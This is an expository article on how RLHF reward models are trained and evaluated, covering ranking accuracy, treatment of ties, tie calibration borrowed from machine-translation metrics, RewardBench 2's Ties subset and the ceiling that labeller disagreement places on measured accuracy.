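# Reward-model ranking accuracy, ties, and the limits of RLHF

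## How RLHF uses a reward model and how its accuracy is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that people can recognise in an answer but struggle to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. Human raters compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices, and further training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Researchers applied RLHF to Atari video games in 2017 and to text soon afterwards, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several training stages. Instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions instead of merely continuing text, usually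 comes first, and many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

The score guides training, so developers want to know how good a reward model is before they rely on it. They usually measure its ranking accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the better response in pairs where the better one is already known. This measure weights trivial and disastrous mistakes equally, which causes most of its problems.

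### From a human choice to a score

RLHF begins with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a language model that can already follow instructions. Training changes a copy of this model, called the policy, $\pi$. For a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$.

For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", two samples from the reference model might be response A, which explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and response B, which claims that the sky reflects the sea. A human labeller prefers A. The prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ (A) and the rejected response $y_l$ (B) make one item of preference data.

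OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set the pattern for a lot of later work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank 4 to 9 responses per prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so one prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

A labeller's choice is binary, while the reward model has to output a number. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, its value by the standard that training is meant to serve, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference:

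$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. The reward gap between two responses is the absolute difference between their true rewards. With a gap of 0, the labeller is equally likely to choose either response. With a gap of 0.8, the labeller chooses the better response 69% of the time, and with a gap of 4, 98%.

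Nobody observes $r^*$. Developers instead train a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a language model whose final layer they replace with one that outputs a single number; $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Its output is the proxy reward. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the preference data and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the labeller actually made. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, that probability is 0.69 and the loss on the pair is 0.37. With the scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.31, the loss rises to 1.17, and the next training step pushes A's score up and B's down.

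The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged. A proxy reward of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

### Training the policy against the score

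With the reward model fixed, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $D$ supplies only the prompts. The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing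 onto a few high-scoring answers.

The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model produces only responses A and B, each half the time, and A scores 0.8 higher. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives A 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.4$ it gives A 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the odds in A's favour are about nine million to one. A real training run only approximates this optimum, but values that small are common enough. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 as its standard setting and 0.0325 with larger reward models of 70 billion parameters, which benefited from the looser penalty where smaller ones did not. Had the reward model swapped the two scores, the same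 formula would have driven the policy to the wrong answer about the sea just as forcefully.

### Three ways of using the score

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N, does not train the policy. A developer draws $N$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Only the order of the scores matters, so cubing every score would not change which response is kept. A survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that a larger $N$ makes it easier to find a response that scores well because of an error in the reward model.

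Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself, and it is what most people mean by the reinforcement learning in RLHF. The algorithm samples responses from the current policy and scores them. It then makes responses above some baseline more probable and responses below it less probable, with a push that grows with the distance from the baseline. That signed distance is the response's advantage. Three algorithms recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in the baseline:

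- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional model to predict the baseline and limits how far one update can move the policy.
- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) tested for RLHF, draws several responses to the same prompt and takes the average score of the others as each one's baseline.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average score of the whole group and, in the formula that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives, divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

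Suppose four responses score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. Under RLOO, the first response has a baseline of 0.27 and an advantage of 0.93. Under GRPO, the group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first response has an advantage of 1.4. Replacing the scores with their cubes would keep their order but change both advantages. The advantages therefore depend on the distances between scores as well as their order, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure those distances.

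Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is the first term, $s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and a loss in terms of the policy alone:

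$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Developers can minimise this loss directly on a fixed set of human choices, without sampling new responses during training. The quantity $s_\pi$ serves as the proxy reward, and one can measure its ranking accuracy the same way as for any other score.

### What ranking accuracy counts

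Let $S$ be a set of prompts, each with one response $y^+$ whose true reward is higher than that of the other response, $y^-$. The ranking accuracy of a reward model on $S$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r_\phi; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[r_\phi(x,y^+) > r_\phi(x,y^-)\big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of pairs and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores reach 50%. The definition assumes a clear winner in every pair; ties, in which both responses have the same true reward, need a rule of their own.

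Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use a stricter form of accuracy, in which $y^+$ must outscore all $K$ worse responses at once. Suppose $y^+$ outscores each of three worse responses on 90% of prompts. It then outscores all three on between 70% and 90% of prompts. The rate is 90% if the failures all fall on the same prompts, and 70% if they never coincide. Accuracy measured on pairs is therefore not comparable to accuracy measured on groups of four, even for the same reward model.

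*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) works this way in five of its six domains, with one correct response among four, so random guessing is only 25% accurate. Reward models that led on the original RewardBench, which used pairs, scored 20 or more points lower on the new test. Its prompts are also harder, so the format explains only part of the drop. The best model averaged 84.1%, scoring 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 66.3% on checking precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u.

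The discussion so far has assumed that someone knows which response has the higher true reward. In practice, the evaluator has only a human label, which is a noisy reading of the true reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller comparing two responses with a reward gap of 0.8 picks the worse one 31% of the time, and a reward model that ranks the pair correctly then counts as wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Some of the disagreements with the first group are surely the labellers' errors, so the remaining 27.6% is not the share of pairs the reward models misjudged. Agreement with labels can also overstate accuracy.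 If labellers share a taste for long answers, a reward model can match their labels closely and still depart from the standard that training is meant to serve.

Ranking accuracy against the true reward and agreement with human labels are therefore separate quantities, although papers often call both "accuracy". Malik and colleagues try to bring the two closer by choosing questions with checkable answers. For instance, a program decides whether a response obeyed a formatting constraint. However, such questions cover only part of what people want from a language model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses "ranking accuracy" for a third quantity, which is how often a language model assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is a property of the policy, and the name "likelihood ranking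 accuracy" distinguishes it from the other two.

According to Shang and colleagues, accuracy became the standard measure despite these complications mainly because it requires only preference labels, which human annotators can supply. Measuring how far a proxy reward lies from the true reward would require values of the true reward, which nobody has. Accuracy also takes little compute, since a developer can calculate it from a fixed file of labelled pairs without training a policy. It has intuitive appeal as well, because if the reward model orders responses as the true reward does, pursuing a higher score should also raise the true reward, though experiments have found a weaker link than this suggests.

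An accuracy figure applies only to the fixed set of pairs it was measured on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training the reward model scores only on-policy responses, those the current policy produces, whereas benchmark pairs are mostly off-policy, from other sources. A reward model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

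Even when measured perfectly on the right pairs, ranking accuracy doesn't reflect how much true reward each mistake loses. For example, a test set might contain 100 prompts, each with two responses that the reference model produces equally often. The gap in true reward between the two responses is 1 on eighty prompts, 2 on ten and 0.01 on the other ten. One reward model misorders only the ten pairs with the smallest gap, and another misorders only the ten with the largest. Both have a ranking accuracy of 90%. Compared with the reference model, a policy that always gives the higher-scoring response gains an average of 0.50 in true reward with the first reward model and 0.30 with the second.

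In general terms, the gain in true reward from training is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

If a reward model has ranking accuracy $a$ on a given set of pairs, how large or small can $G(\pi)$ be for a policy trained against it?

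## How ties change the accuracy a reward model can reach

To bound the gain, we first have to define the accuracy $a$, including how it treats pairs in which neither response is better. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers. Such ties are common in machine translation, where expert raters count errors. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) report in *Ties Matter* that 53% of the English-to-German pairs in one large evaluation had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. They expect more ties as translation systems improve.

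### Three scoring rules

An evaluator can treat a tie in true reward in one of three ways:

- Drop the pair and compute accuracy on the rest.
- Pick a winner at random and count the reward model as right if it agrees.
- Keep the tie as a third possible verdict, so that the reward model is right only if it gives both responses the same score.

Razin and colleagues use the last of these, the sign rule. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ over pairs of responses, they define accuracy as

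$$\mathrm{acc}(r_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

where the sign of a number is 1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.

Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs in a test set are ties. The table gives the expected accuracy of three reward models. A proxy tie gets half credit on any pair that has a winner under the rule.

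| Reward model | Drop ties | Random winner | Sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the other 80 pairs correctly, never gives equal scores | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Equals the true reward | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gives every response the same score | 50% | 50% | 20% |

When coin flips decide the winners of 20 out of 100 pairs, the highest expected accuracy for any reward model is 90%. A reward model that orders the other 80 pairs correctly and never ties could score anywhere from 86% to 94% through ordinary luck.

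The choice of rule can also change which of two reward models looks better. Suppose one model orders 95% of the 80 clear pairs correctly and never gives two responses equal scores, while another orders 85% correctly but gives equal scores on 70% of the true ties. The first model leads 95% to 85% if the evaluator drops ties and 86% to 78% with random winners, but it trails 76% to 82% under the sign rule.

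Reward models score lower when the test includes ties. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) let annotators mark a pair as tied when comparing text, images, audio, video or 3D objects. Their reward model's accuracy was 73.68% on the pairs with a winner and 65.36% when it also had to identify ties.

Proxy ties, where a reward model gives two responses equal scores, require a separate decision because they can occur even when one response is clearly better. They are rare with continuous scores but common when language models grade responses with whole numbers. *IdeaReward* (2026), which compares evaluators of research ideas, found that such graders often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs, while its own continuous reward models tied on about 1% at most.

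The usual definition of accuracy uses a strict inequality, so every proxy tie counts as a mistake. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) and *IRPM* (2026) instead give ties half credit, because a coin flip between the two responses would be right half the time. Malik and colleagues extended this idea when they had language models rate four responses from 1 to 10. A correct response that shared the top rating with one other earned 0.5, with two others 0.33, and with all three 0.25. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports accuracy both without proxy ties and with half credit for them.

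The way an evaluator counts ties can change the order of a leaderboard. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, VisionReward produces no preference on 21% of pairs. It ranks second of nine models if the evaluator leaves those pairs out and seventh if they count as wrong. Only three of the nine models keep the same rank under both rules.

A developer can also remove most proxy ties. In the *IRPM* experiments, averaging eight sampled scores for each response cut the proxy tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47%. Averaging helps if one response is better and the whole-number scale was too coarse to show it. If the responses are equally good, averaging replaces a correct tie with an arbitrary preference, which lowers accuracy under the sign rule.

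### Accuracies that no reward model can have

The sign rule makes some accuracy values impossible. Razin and colleagues call an accuracy attainable if at least one reward model has exactly that accuracy for the given prompt, true reward and distribution over pairs.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with the same true reward. A pair counts as right only if its two scores are equal, which leaves three cases:

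- All three scores are equal, and all 3 pairs are right.
- Two scores are equal and the other differs, and 1 pair is right.
- All three scores differ, and 0 pairs are right.

A reward model cannot get exactly 2 pairs right, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The attainable accuracies are therefore 0, 1/3 and 1.

The gap below perfect accuracy remains when there are more responses. Among $n$ equally good responses, the best imperfect reward model gives $n-1$ of them the same score and the remaining one a different score. It gets $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs wrong, or a fraction $2/n$. For the seven colours of the rainbow, a reward model that scores six alike and the seventh a millionth higher gets 15 of 21 pairs right, or 71%, and no reward model can have an accuracy between that and 100%.

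The gap closes if only two of the three responses are equal. Let A and B have the same true reward and C a lower one. Every count from 0 to 3 is now possible:

| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only the pair A–B needs equal scores here, so no other pair is forced to have them. The possible number of correct pairs also depends on which pairs are tested. If A, B and C are equal but the test set contains only the pairs A–B and B–C, a reward model can get 0, 1 or 2 right. Every count is therefore possible in a benchmark that uses each response in just one pair, while many may be impossible in one that tests every pair of responses to a prompt.

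Razin and colleagues need the definition for a theorem about training speed. For almost any two accuracy values, they construct a reward model with each, such that one trains the policy slowly and the other quickly. No such construction is possible for an accuracy of 2/3 on three equal responses.

Choosing winners at random between tied responses can also make some accuracy values impossible. If an evaluator flips a coin for each pair among three equal responses, a quarter of the time the results form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward model can then get all 3 pairs right, and one that gives the responses three different scores gets either 1 or 2 right.

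### Counting close scores as ties

The sign rule treats a score difference of a millionth the same as one of a thousand. The obvious fix is to count two scores as tied when they differ by less than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

With a tolerance of 1, scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C tie A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the three responses are equally good, the reward model gets 2 of 3 pairs right, which is impossible when only exactly equal scores count as ties. The tolerance makes this result possible, but tying is no longer transitive, so ties between A and B and between B and C do not guarantee a tie between A and C.

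This problem also arises in human choices. Someone who cannot taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, may still prefer 9 grams to 7. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. The resulting orderings, called semiorders, are substantially equivalent to a numerical utility with a just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. Luce allowed this difference to vary with the level of utility, so one fixed tolerance is a special case.

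Intransitive ties may thus describe human raters quite well. They become a problem when an evaluator applies a tolerance to the true reward but counts the reward model's scores as tied only if they are exactly equal. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and raters notice only gaps of 1 or more. They will call A and B a tie, call B and C a tie, and prefer A to C. Under exact equality, a reward model that reproduces the true reward perfectly gets 1 of the 3 pairs right. A reward model that gives all three the same score gets 2 right, the most any model can. If the evaluator also applies a tolerance of 1 to the reward model's scores, the perfect model gets all 3 right.

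Even with a tolerance on both sides, the measured accuracy depends on the tolerance's size. For example, suppose two of four pairs are ties, on which a reward model's scores differ by 0.05 and 0.3. The other two have a clear winner, which the model scores higher by 0.2 and 1.0. Its accuracy is 50% with a tolerance of 0.01, 75% with 0.1, 50% with 0.25, 75% with 0.5 and 50% with 2. A wider tolerance correctly counts more of the true ties as ties, but it also counts correctly ranked pairs as ties.

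Accuracy at a fixed tolerance depends just as much on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten lowers the accuracy at a tolerance of 0.1 from 75% to 50%, because the smallest difference becomes 0.5, which is above the tolerance. Best-of-N still keeps the same responses, and the optimal policy in RLHF is unchanged if the developer also multiplies $\beta$ by ten.

An evaluator could use the Bradley-Terry model to set the tolerance. If a reward model's scores predict choices through the logistic function, a difference of 0.1 means that a labeller picks the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. Reward models trained in other ways lack this interpretation, so evaluators tend to rescale their scores before applying a tolerance. *IdeaReward*, for example, defines a near-tie in proxy reward as a difference below 0.1 after normalising the scores within each task. Its reward models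 produce such near-ties on fewer than 8% of pairs, but a different normalisation could change that figure.

### Kendall's tau and tie calibration

Machine-translation researchers have tested several of these options on real data. Their automatic metrics score translations much as reward models score responses, and the annual Workshop on Machine Translation compares the metrics with human scores. The workshop usually uses Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is the number of pairs a metric orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total. It changed how it treats ties four times between 2010 and 2022.

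Let $C$ be the number of pairs in the same order under both scores and $D$ the number in opposite orders. $T_h$ counts ties in the human scores only, $T_m$ ties in the metric only, and $T_{hm}$ ties in both. Deutsch and colleagues compare the following formulas, among others:

| Statistic | Formula | Ties in human scores | Ties in the metric only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_{10}$ | $(C-D-T_m)/(C+D+T_m)$ | Dropped | Wrong |
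| $\tau_{13}$ | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | Dropped | Dropped |
| $\tau_{14}$ | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_m)$ | Dropped | Half credit |
| $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ | $(C+T_{hm})/(C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm})$ | Right if the metric ties too | Wrong |

Each of the first three corresponds to one of the three treatments of proxy ties, and adding 1 to it and halving the result gives the accuracy under that treatment. Deutsch and colleagues propose the last one, which applies the sign rule to human scores.

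They illustrate the difference with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong on one pair out of 15. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates six pairs that the raters scored as ties. The first three statistics all give the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0. Under $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$, the first gets 93% and the second 60%.

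Dropping ties also makes an evaluation easy to game. The 2022 workshop calculated a variant called $\tau_b$ separately for each source sentence and averaged the results. $\tau_b$ is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so the average excluded those sentences. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a strong metric, Metric-X, into a few coarse buckets. This excluded difficult sentences, whose translations had similar scores, and raised the average correlation by a large margin. A reward-model benchmark that leaves out proxy ties has the same weakness, because a reward model can avoid being tested on hard pairs by giving both responses the same score.

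The sign rule removes this loophole but disadvantages continuous metrics, which rarely tie. On the English-to-German data, Metric-X tied on 0.7% of pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts the language model GPT-4 for a score, tied on 69.6%. To compare them fairly, Deutsch and colleagues introduced tie calibration. For each metric, the procedure tries every difference between two scores as a tolerance and keeps the one that gives the highest $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$.

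GEMBA-GPT-4's rank among 18 metrics depended heavily on the statistic. It came first under $\tau_b$, fifteenth under $\tau_{10}$ and sixth under $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ with tie calibration. Metric-X led the calibrated ranking with 60.5%, only 7.1 points above the 53.4% scored by a dummy metric that declares every pair a tie. A large enough tolerance makes any metric declare every pair a tie, so no metric can score below the dummy after calibration. REUSE, whose correlation with the human scores was slightly negative, also scored 53.4%. Calibrated scores should therefore be reported with the share of tied pairs.

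The best tolerance varied widely between metrics. It was 0.04 for Metric-X and 15 for the GPT-3.5 version of GEMBA, which scores on a much wider scale. It also depended on the data. For BLEURT-20, a tolerance chosen on one year's English-to-German data worked almost as well on the other year's. For Chinese-to-English it transferred poorly, probably because ties made up 23% of the pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues therefore tune the tolerance on the same data they use to rank the metrics. This is reasonable for comparing metrics, since each gets its most favourable setting, but we can't learn from it how large a score difference matters on other data.

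*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) applied the method to language-model evaluation, where human ratings tied on 55.7% of pairs. It chose one tolerance per metric across all tasks instead of one per task. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) tested such statistics with sentinel metrics, which are deliberately given incomplete information and so should rank low. One sentinel scored translations without access to the source text, yet its rank varied from 6th to 16th depending on the statistic.

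### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues avoid a tolerance in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. They wrote its 102 prompts by hand, with some help from AI models. Each prompt, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has several equally valid answers and many wrong ones. They generated right and wrong responses by varying the instructions to a language model, then checked the responses manually.

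The score for this domain combines two tests. The first is whether every correct response outscores every incorrect one. The second compares two differences in proxy reward:

$$\min_{\text{correct}} r_\phi - \max_{\text{incorrect}} r_\phi \;>\; \max_{\text{correct}} r_\phi - \min_{\text{correct}} r_\phi$$

The left side is the margin between the worst-scoring correct response and the best-scoring incorrect one. The right side is the spread among the correct responses. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.7, "blue" 1.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.9. The margin is 0.6 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both tests. If "red" scored 4.0 instead, the model would still score every correct answer above the wrong one, but it would fail the second test because the spread would be 2.5, larger than the margin.

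Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither result. A continuous reward model can also pass without producing equal scores, as long as the arbitrary differences between its scores for correct answers are smaller than the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers. Malik and colleagues want this because RLHF should push a policy towards correct answers more strongly than towards one correct answer over another.

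Results on Ties differ quite a bit from those in the other domains. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average but scored 81.2% on Ties, below the best listed score of 90.6% from LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model that acts as a judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B averaged 75.5% overall but only 67.4% on Ties. Ties has just 102 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but gaps of 20 points are hard to attribute to chance.

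Training data and the starting model both seem to affect a reward model's score on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. The best model trained on one dataset scored 62.4%, the best trained on the other scored 56.0%, and the best trained on both scored 87.6%. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B instead of the base version raised the score from 54.1% to 76.4%. Each figure comes from the strongest of several training runs, so this selection may explain part of the differences.

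The Ties score correlated less with best-of-N performance than most other domain scores did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the downstream tasks, none of which directly tests the skill that Ties measures. The weaker correlation also fits how best-of-N works, since choosing "red" over "green" doesn't lower performance if both are correct.

The Ties score counts for a sixth of the RewardBench 2 average, although its prompts make up only 5% of the benchmark and it is scored differently from the other five domains. The scoring rule requires someone to know in advance which responses are equally good. That is easy when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, but two essays or two pieces of advice rarely have exactly the same true reward, and a human label is often the only evidence of which is slightly better.

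## Why near-equal responses put a ceiling on measured accuracy

Even a reward model that orders every pair as the true reward does will score below 100% accuracy against human labels, because people sometimes choose the worse response. They do so most often when the two responses are nearly equal, so a test set full of near-ties lowers the highest accuracy that any reward model can be expected to reach.

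### The highest expected agreement

A perfect reward model always picks the better response, so under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that it agrees with a labeller is $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The last column of the table shows how often it agrees with the majority vote of three labellers.

| Reward gap | Agreement with one labeller | Agreement with a majority of three |
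|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |

On an equal mix of pairs with gaps of 0.2, 1 and 2, a perfect reward model is expected to agree with 72% of single labels.

Let $p$ be the probability that a random labeller chooses the more popular response in a pair, so that $p$ is at least 1/2. A reward model that picks this response agrees with the labeller with probability $p$, and one that picks the other response agrees with probability $1-p$, which is no higher. The highest expected accuracy for any reward model over the whole test set is therefore the average of $p$, called the agreement ceiling, $C$. A reward model can still exceed $C$ by luck. On 1,000 pairs with the mix above, chance moves a perfect model's score by up to about 3 points in either direction.

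The ceiling depends on which pairs the evaluator includes. Excluding pairs with a gap of 0.2 raises it from 72% to 81%. Collecting three labels per pair instead raises it to 79%, but the extra labels help least on near-ties. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of RLHF for summaries, reports that, with real labels, taking the most common of three raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

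### Why annotator agreement is not the ceiling

Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, which is too few to determine $p$. Researchers often use the rate at which two annotators agree as the ceiling instead. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the claim that this rate is the ceiling in journal papers, university lectures and textbook slides, and tested it with simulations.

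In the simplest simulation, two annotators label each item at random, with probabilities given by the same logistic function. A logistic regression then learns from 1,000 of their labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model does better because it always predicts the likelier label, while each annotator sometimes gives the other one. When Richie and colleagues hid a variable that influenced the annotators, the model's kappa could fall below the annotators'. A good model should therefore exceed annotator agreement, though a poor one may not reach it.

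We can work out how far above annotator agreement the ceiling can lie. Two annotators who label a pair independently agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Writing $p = \tfrac12 + m$, with $m$ between 0 and 1/2, turns this into $\tfrac12 + 2m^2$. Averaging over all pairs gives the agreement rate $q$ and the ceiling $C$:

$$q = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[m^2], \qquad C = \tfrac12 + \mathbb{E}[m]$$

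Since $m$ is at most 1/2, $2m^2$ is at most $m$, and so $q \le C$. For the upper end, the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so $\mathbb{E}[m]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[m^2] = (q-\tfrac12)/2$. Together these give

$$q \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\frac{q-\tfrac12}{2}}$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if all annotators agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. In the earlier mix of three gaps, two annotators agree on only 63% of pairs, although the ceiling is 72%.

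The derivation assumes that annotators are exchangeable, meaning that both labels on a given pair are independent draws with the same $p$. Random assignment from a large pool comes close to this, but two fixed annotators with opposite tastes violate it. If one always prefers the shorter response and the other the longer, they never agree, yet a reward model that favours short responses matches half of their labels. Annotators who confer inflate agreement instead. If they copy each other's coin flips, they agree 100% of the time, but no reward model can expect to match more than half of their labels. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed.

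The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so the formula gives a ceiling between 73% and 84%. The reward models' accuracy of 72.4% could therefore be up to 11 points below the ceiling, even though it almost equals the labellers' agreement rate. OpenAI also hired a separate group of labellers who supplied no training data and took no screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, which implies a ceiling between 77% and 87%. The ceiling therefore depends on who does the labelling, even for similar tasks at one company.

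Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that in a large pool, annotators' average accuracy against the truth is at most the square root of their agreement rate. They assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Agreement of 73% then limits average accuracy to about 85%.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, with only two possible labels, a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with human labels, provided that the model is right at least half the time on the items the humans got wrong. A reward model with 72% agreement would then rank at least 72% of pairs correctly. The condition fails if the reward model has learned the labellers' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

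### Careless labels, near-ties and differences in taste

A developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone why people disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. Careless labelling, near-ties and stable differences between people all lower the agreement ceiling, but they need different remedies.

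If labellers carelessly choose at random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs, the ceiling falls from $C$ to $\tfrac12 + (1-\varepsilon)(C - \tfrac12)$. With 10% random choices, a ceiling of 72% falls to 70%. Carelessness affects obvious pairs as much as close ones, so a developer can detect it by mixing in pairs with a clear answer. The developer can also reduce it by paying for better work.

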